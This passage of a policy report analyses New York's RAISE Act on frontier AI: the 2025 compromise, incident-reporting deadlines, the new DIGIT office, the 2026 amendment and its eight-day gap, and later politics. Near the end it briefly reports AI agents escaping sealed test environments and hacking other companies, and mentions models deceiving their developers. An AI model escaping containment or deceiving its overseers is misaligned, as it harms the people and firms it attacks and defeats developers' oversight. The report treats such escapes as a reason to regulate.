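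Under either text, suspicion alone does not start the reporting period, but under the agreement the developer cannot wait until it is certain. If its engineers find records at noon on Wednesday showing that the model probably caused the injuries, the report is due by noon on Saturday. If they did not confirm this until the third Monday after the investigation began, the rewrite would have given the developer fifteen more days from that Monday, so the state might have received no report for five weeks. The reasonable-belief rule can therefore save more time than the shorter deadline does.

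The statute joins the two starting points with "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would let a developer delay its report by delaying its conclusion.

Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies might struggle to meet the three-day deadline because the period after an incident is usually chaotic. Under the section published by the New York State Senate, however, the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

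The sponsors did not recover the passed bill's broader list of reportable events. The agreement used California's definition, which mostly requires actual harm. Berman and Oberfield counted this among the industry's successes, writing that only "more egregious acts" would be reportable. City & State understated the difference when it wrote that the passed bill had gone "a little further" than the agreement. The sponsors secured fast reporting after most kinds of harm, but the state lost much of the advance warning that the passed bill would have given it.

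They also claimed in their release that the law "expands access" to incident reports, but did not say whose. They cannot have meant the public's, because the later text exempts the reports from New York's freedom of information law. The new office can share the reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

### Safety plans, the new office and fines

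The agreement required large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their safety frameworks. Atleson told Cybersecurity Law Report that a framework might look no different without the added words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical.

The words probably have some legal use. If a company described its testing for biological weapons risks in one sentence, New York's attorney general could argue that it had broken the law, while California's would find that argument harder to make. But a company could describe a weak precaution in great detail and comply with both laws. The bill the legislature passed had required the protections to be reasonable, and the sponsors did not get that requirement back.

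The new office may matter more to the sponsors. It would be part of the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers, though City & State and Andrews both call the agency the Department of Finance. According to the sponsors' release, the office would enforce the law, issue regulations, charge developers fees to cover its costs and publish an annual report. MultiState notes that California's law has no comparable fee.

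Borgia called the choice of department "extremely significant". He described it as one of the country's most aggressive technology regulators and said it was willing to write many rules. Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, expected the department to supervise AI developers much as it supervises banks. He was less sure how it would handle unclear cases, such as whether a particular event counts as a critical safety incident.

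The January bill allowed the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState. The office could therefore ask developers for more information without a new law, which could restore some of what the sponsors had lost. It could not easily restore the deployment prohibition this way, because requiring reports would not let it stop releases. The office answers to the governor, so how much it does will depend on her and her successors.

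The sponsors' release somewhat overstated the office's role by calling it the law's enforcer. The attorney general kept the power to sue over missing reports, false statements and failures to follow frameworks. The office itself can impose penalties only when a large developer fails to register properly or pay its fees, and those penalties start at $1,000 a day. Berman and Oberfield thought the department's powers were narrower than the sponsors had hoped.

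Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that Hochul had wanted a flat maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, so the $3 million maximum for repeat violations was a concession, though the extra $2 million is small for companies with billions in revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, according to Levi and colleagues, and a company might take that more seriously than the fine.

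### What Hochul kept

Hochul kept California's SB 53 as the base of the law, including its definitions and $500 million revenue threshold. The law left out the passed bill's special provision for distilled models.

She also removed the deployment prohibition. Published descriptions of its replacement vary. City & State wrote that developers would only have to provide a warning as part of their safety plan. MultiState wrote that they would only have to submit a report assessing the risk. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the text, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must publish a summary of the assessments when it releases the model.

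As under the rewrite, a company could release a model it considered dangerous if its own framework allowed this. Atleson compared the two versions of the act and called a duty to put safeguards in place "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

The start date moved from March 2026 to 1 January 2027, a year after California's law took effect, so developers would have no duties under New York's law during 2026. Berman and Oberfield list timing among the main points on which Hochul negotiated. Nobody has reported what start date her rewrite proposed, so it is unclear whether she got the full delay she wanted.

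The passed bill's exemption for academic research and its limit to models with a connection to New York also remained, though neither side presented these clauses as a victory. MultiState suggests that the limit could help the state in court if opponents argue that New York is unconstitutionally regulating business in other states.

### How people judged the deal

People judged the agreement differently partly because they compared it with different texts. It was much weaker than the bill the legislature had passed, somewhat stronger than Hochul's first offer, and went somewhat further than California's SB 53. If Hochul had vetoed the bill, SB 53 would still have applied to the leading developers, so the differences between the agreement and SB 53 are roughly what the deal added compared with a veto.

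Gounardes compared the RAISE Act with California's SB 53. He told City & State that technology companies and venture capitalists had tried to write their own safety laws, and that New York had now passed "the strongest law in the country". Texas and Colorado had also passed AI laws, but Levi and colleagues note that these were more concerned with unlawful discrimination, which leaves SB 53 as the main law to compare with New York's.

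New York's version was stricter than California's law on reporting speed, the detail of safety plans, oversight and fines for repeat violations. Unlike California's law, it did not protect whistleblowers, which Agarwal called a big difference. Gounardes's claim is still reasonable for developers' duties, though he was comparing the law with the California law Hochul had tried to copy, not with the bill he had passed in June.

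Bores made a similar comparison, telling City & State that the sponsors had moved the bill "beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was not the ceiling. In the statement that Axios quoted, he compared the result with having no New York law at all, claiming to have defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill and an attempt by Trump to stop it through executive action. The claim about Trump was premature, since Levi and colleagues thought a federal challenge to the law was likely.

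Hochul compared the law with SB 53 too, but stressed their similarities. In her press release, she said it built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The sponsors' release the same day listed the ways New York had gone further. Both descriptions were accurate, but neither release dwelt on what the bill had lost since the legislature passed it.

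In one headline, City & State called the regulations "watered down", which was true compared with the bill passed in June, and said lawmakers "still got some wins", which was true compared with the rewrite. Field also used the June text as the baseline when he wrote that the bill had been "defanged".

Berman and Oberfield judged the sponsors' gains least favorably. They wrote that the law did not go substantively further than SB 53, although they also reported that New York had kept the seventy-two-hour deadline and rejected a fifteen-day one. Their view is easier to defend if it is about how much companies would have to change. Atleson estimated that a developer already complying with California's law would be "most of the way there" in New York, and said the differences generally did not make compliance harder.

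Some lawyers objected to even small differences between the two laws. Bradford Newman, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the laws were "perfect examples" of why Congress should override the states. Danny Tobey of DLA Piper, however, saw them as a possible basis for a federal standard.

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the outcome on the day of the signing. Samuels called "aligning the RAISE Act largely with California's AI law" a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy, and thanked Hochul for her leadership. Samuels acknowledged only through the word "largely" that New York had not copied California exactly, and she did not object to the differences. The association had asked for a closer match with SB 53, but it evidently found the concessions to the sponsors tolerable.

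OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supported the signed law, also judged it by its similarity to California's. Their support is weak evidence about how demanding the law is, because they already had to meet most of its requirements in California and matching rules would save them some trouble.

Leading the Future does not appear to have commented publicly on the signing. In November, the super PAC had criticized the passed bill, complaining of a patchwork of state laws. The agreement partly addressed that complaint, but not the group's broader objection to any state regulation of AI.

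The bill's supporters outside the legislature were more pleased than their earlier demands would suggest. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced on 20 December that parents and the sponsors had pushed the RAISE Act's "critical AI protections over the finish line", and called the signing a victory over super PACs and a rebuke to the industry's influence in the White House. Five days earlier, its director, Haworth, had urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. She did sign that text, but the legislature had agreed to replace most of it, which the group's statement did not mention. Calling the signing a victory made sense only in comparison with a veto, which the bill's opponents had sought in June.

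Travis Hall, who directs state policy work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was more restrained. He told Andrews that he applauded both states for taking initial steps, but that their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". He judged the agreement against the goal of effective oversight of AI, for which he considered transparency only "a baseline", and did not compare it with any earlier draft.

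## January to December 2026: whether the agreement was kept

The legislature kept its promise, though later than expected, by passing the chapter amendment in March 2026. The enacted text contains every major term reported in December. It omits one small allowance for developers that Hochul had listed in her memorandum, and it adds a requirement that developers disclose who owns them. Because of the delay, the original bill, including its deployment prohibition, appears to have been in force for eight days.

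### How the amendment passed

Lawmakers introduced A9449 in the Assembly on 6 January, the day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState. The identical Senate bill, S8828, went to the Rules Committee on 8 January, and the Senate passed it on 28 January, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's record. The bill then spent four weeks in the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee. On 25 February the Assembly replaced its own bill with the Senate's, because both houses have to pass the same bill, and it passed S8828 on 11 March. The Senate delivered the bill to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

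In December 2025, the National Law Review reported that lawmakers were committed to approving the changes in January. The Senate did so, but the Assembly did not vote until March, which was still within the usual period for chapter amendments. There is no sign that either house tried to reopen the deal. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time its sponsors amend it, and no letter was added to S8828.

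### The enacted text and the December terms

The table compares the terms reported in December with S8828, which the New York State Senate publishes.

| Term reported in December 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|
| Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Kept |
| Detailed safety frameworks with standardized criteria | Kept, with ten required subjects |
| Incident reports within 72 hours of a finding or a reasonable belief | Kept |
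| Allowance for developers whose models outsiders have modified | Missing |
| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Kept |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers | Kept |
| No deployment prohibition | Kept |
| Start on 1 January 2027 | Kept |

The reporting section has no clause about a developer's limited knowledge of a modified model. The closest provision lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for a harm, but it doesn't cover the contents of a report. The omission probably matters little, because a company can still say in a report what it doesn't know. The new office could also allow for this limited knowledge in its regulations.

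The main addition is the ownership disclosure. A large developer must register with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. If the company is privately held, it must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. December's announcements mentioned the fees but, as far as is known, not the ownership disclosure. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, finds no equivalent requirement in SB 53.

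New York forbids releases only by companies that have not filed their paperwork or paid their fees. The statute gives the office no power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous. A company that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, on top of any fine the attorney general wins in court.

A smaller change strengthens the requirement for quarterly summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement in New York, but only has to give notice in California.

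The text also adopts a provision of SB 53 that lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would send New York copies of its federal reports. The law firm Davis Polk points out that no such federal standard exists yet.

Some summaries overstate how much the amendment weakened the bill, and others understate it. Cooley writes that it removed an annual audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, but the sponsors had taken both out before the bill passed. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) describes the amendment as adding reporting and registration requirements. The amendment did add them, but it also repealed the entire text of the passed bill.

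### Eight days in March

The bill as passed was due to take effect on Thursday 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. The amendment to postpone it reached her on the 20th, and she signed it on the 27th. On the plain wording, the original RAISE Act was in force from the 19th until the 27th.

The amendment's drafters seem to have assumed that Hochul would sign it before the passed bill took effect. One section of S8828, effective on her signature, moves the passed bill's start to 1 January 2027. The repeal of the old text and its replacement take effect "on the same date" as the passed bill. If she had signed by 18 March, the old text would have been repealed on the day it took effect and never applied to anyone. She signed on 27 March, so the amendment postponed a start date that had already passed.

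A lawyer reading the text literally could argue that the new text therefore also began to apply in March 2026. The legislature plainly did not intend that, and both Cooley and Davis Polk give 1 January 2027 as the starting date, though neither mentions the gap. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), a list for March, includes three other 2025 laws that took effect on the 19th, each with its own chapter amendment, but not the RAISE Act. The list may be incomplete, or the Assembly's staff may have thought the March date no longer applied.

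For those eight days, a company that released a frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been breaking New York law. There is no report that the attorney general, Letitia James, tried to enforce the act, and lawyers had been telling clients since December to prepare for the amended version. The episode matters more because it shows the risk Hochul took by signing first: the original bill could come into force even if the legislature kept its promise but acted slowly. Her own office may have caused the last part of the delay, because the governor's staff usually decides when to call up a bill, and this one waited nine days after the Assembly passed it.

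### The primary

By June 2026, the super PAC network Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, far more than any sum documented in the campaign against the bill. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary that month.

Four other super PACs spent $6.5 million supporting Bores or attacking his opponents, according to *The New York Times*. One of his backers was allied with Public First Action, a nonprofit that had received $20 million from Anthropic, although the company said its donation could not be used for federal elections. Spending was close to even and the race had several well-known candidates, so the result is poor evidence that the attacks beat him and no evidence about the terms of the deal, which had been law for three months.

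*Politico* described the network's plan as hurting Bores so badly that other politicians would avoid regulating AI. If that was the plan, it had not obviously worked by the autumn. Illinois enacted its own AI law the month after Bores lost, and Hochul was talking about stricter rules two months after that.

### Illinois and the ceiling

During the December talks, one of Lapowsky's sources predicted that if New York copied SB 53, other states would not go further than California's law. Illinois is the best test so far. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits, which neither California's law nor New York's does. Gounardes and Bores had given up an audit requirement before their bill reached a vote.

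The strong form of the prediction was therefore wrong. California and New York, two large states, had settled on mostly the same text, and Illinois went beyond it within four months of New York's final signature. But New York never copied SB 53 exactly, as the source had feared it would. Its shorter deadline and new office may have shown other legislatures that the industry would tolerate additions to SB 53. Nobody can know, either, whether Illinois would have gone further, perhaps by banning unsafe releases, if New York had kept its own ban.

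A weaker version of the prediction is better supported. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a commentary by Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in February that lawmakers in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53. California's text had become the usual starting point, so its definitions and its choice of disclosure over prohibition have considerable influence even in states that add to them.

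Illinois also gives some support to the other side of the argument. Samuels had wanted matching laws so that companies would have a single set of rules. In February Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that the feared thicket of state laws had not appeared for frontier models. By July one state required audits, another required reports within seventy-two hours and a third required them within fifteen days. Even before that, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, had called some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's. A company can still meet all of these duties at once, but the uniform standard that Hochul advertised when she signed the bill has not lasted.

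Matching California may have helped New York in Washington. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of Trump's executive order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, and that the published order did not. They concluded from this one deletion that neither state's act was still a main target, but the deletion was made before Trump signed the order, and so before New York had agreed to anything. By March, according to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and a federal statute could displace a copy of SB 53 as easily as a stronger bill.

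### Hochul's second thoughts

No participant has published a full account of the talks. The fullest accounts from the sponsors are still the interviews that Gounardes gave in January and Bores gave in May. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that Hochul never publicly explained why she moved the bill toward SB 53, and guess that she thought California's approach was less likely to provoke the industry. In her approval memorandum, she gave only a partial reason, that the bill lacked specificity.

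On 21 September 2026, Hochul held a news conference about the act in Manhattan with Gounardes, Bores and James. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be deputy director of the new office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul also said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", and the radio station WRFA reported that she would explore ways to build on the act in the coming months.

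Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a significant about-face for a governor who had watered the bill down a year earlier. Hochul's tone had changed, but Spangler notes that Newsom had recently proposed kill switches in California. She was therefore moving toward California's position in both years, which meant weakening New York's bill in 2025 and would mean strengthening the law in 2026. In November she vetoed the bill that would have required warnings about AI's accuracy, so she had not become a reliable opponent of the industry.

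The deployment prohibition that the sponsors lost applied before release, when a company still had sole control of its model. A kill switch would not replace it, because it would let the company or the government shut a model down in an emergency only after the model was already in use. It would do little about models that developers publish for anyone to download. It would also probably need a new law, since DIGIT's rulemaking power hardly extends to ordering companies to build a shutdown mechanism.

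Hochul spoke after several cases in which companies' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The passed bill could have required reports of such escapes even if nobody was hurt. Under the enacted text, which reflects the December compromise on incident reports, an escape that injured nobody would most likely have to be reported only if the model had also deceived its developer. DIGIT could arguably close part of this gap itself by requiring reports of such escapes.

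James's office had meanwhile publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. But unlike California's law, the act still doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

At the start of December 2026, none of the act's duties were yet binding. Spangler reported that the state would require developers to register from November, but the registration section does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The earlier date presumably gives companies time to file before January, when it becomes unlawful for a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. Hochul had promised DIGIT more full-time staff but had publicly named only Gilman. Neither she nor the sponsors were known to have proposed restoring the deployment prohibition. DIGIT's first annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act, is not due until 2028.
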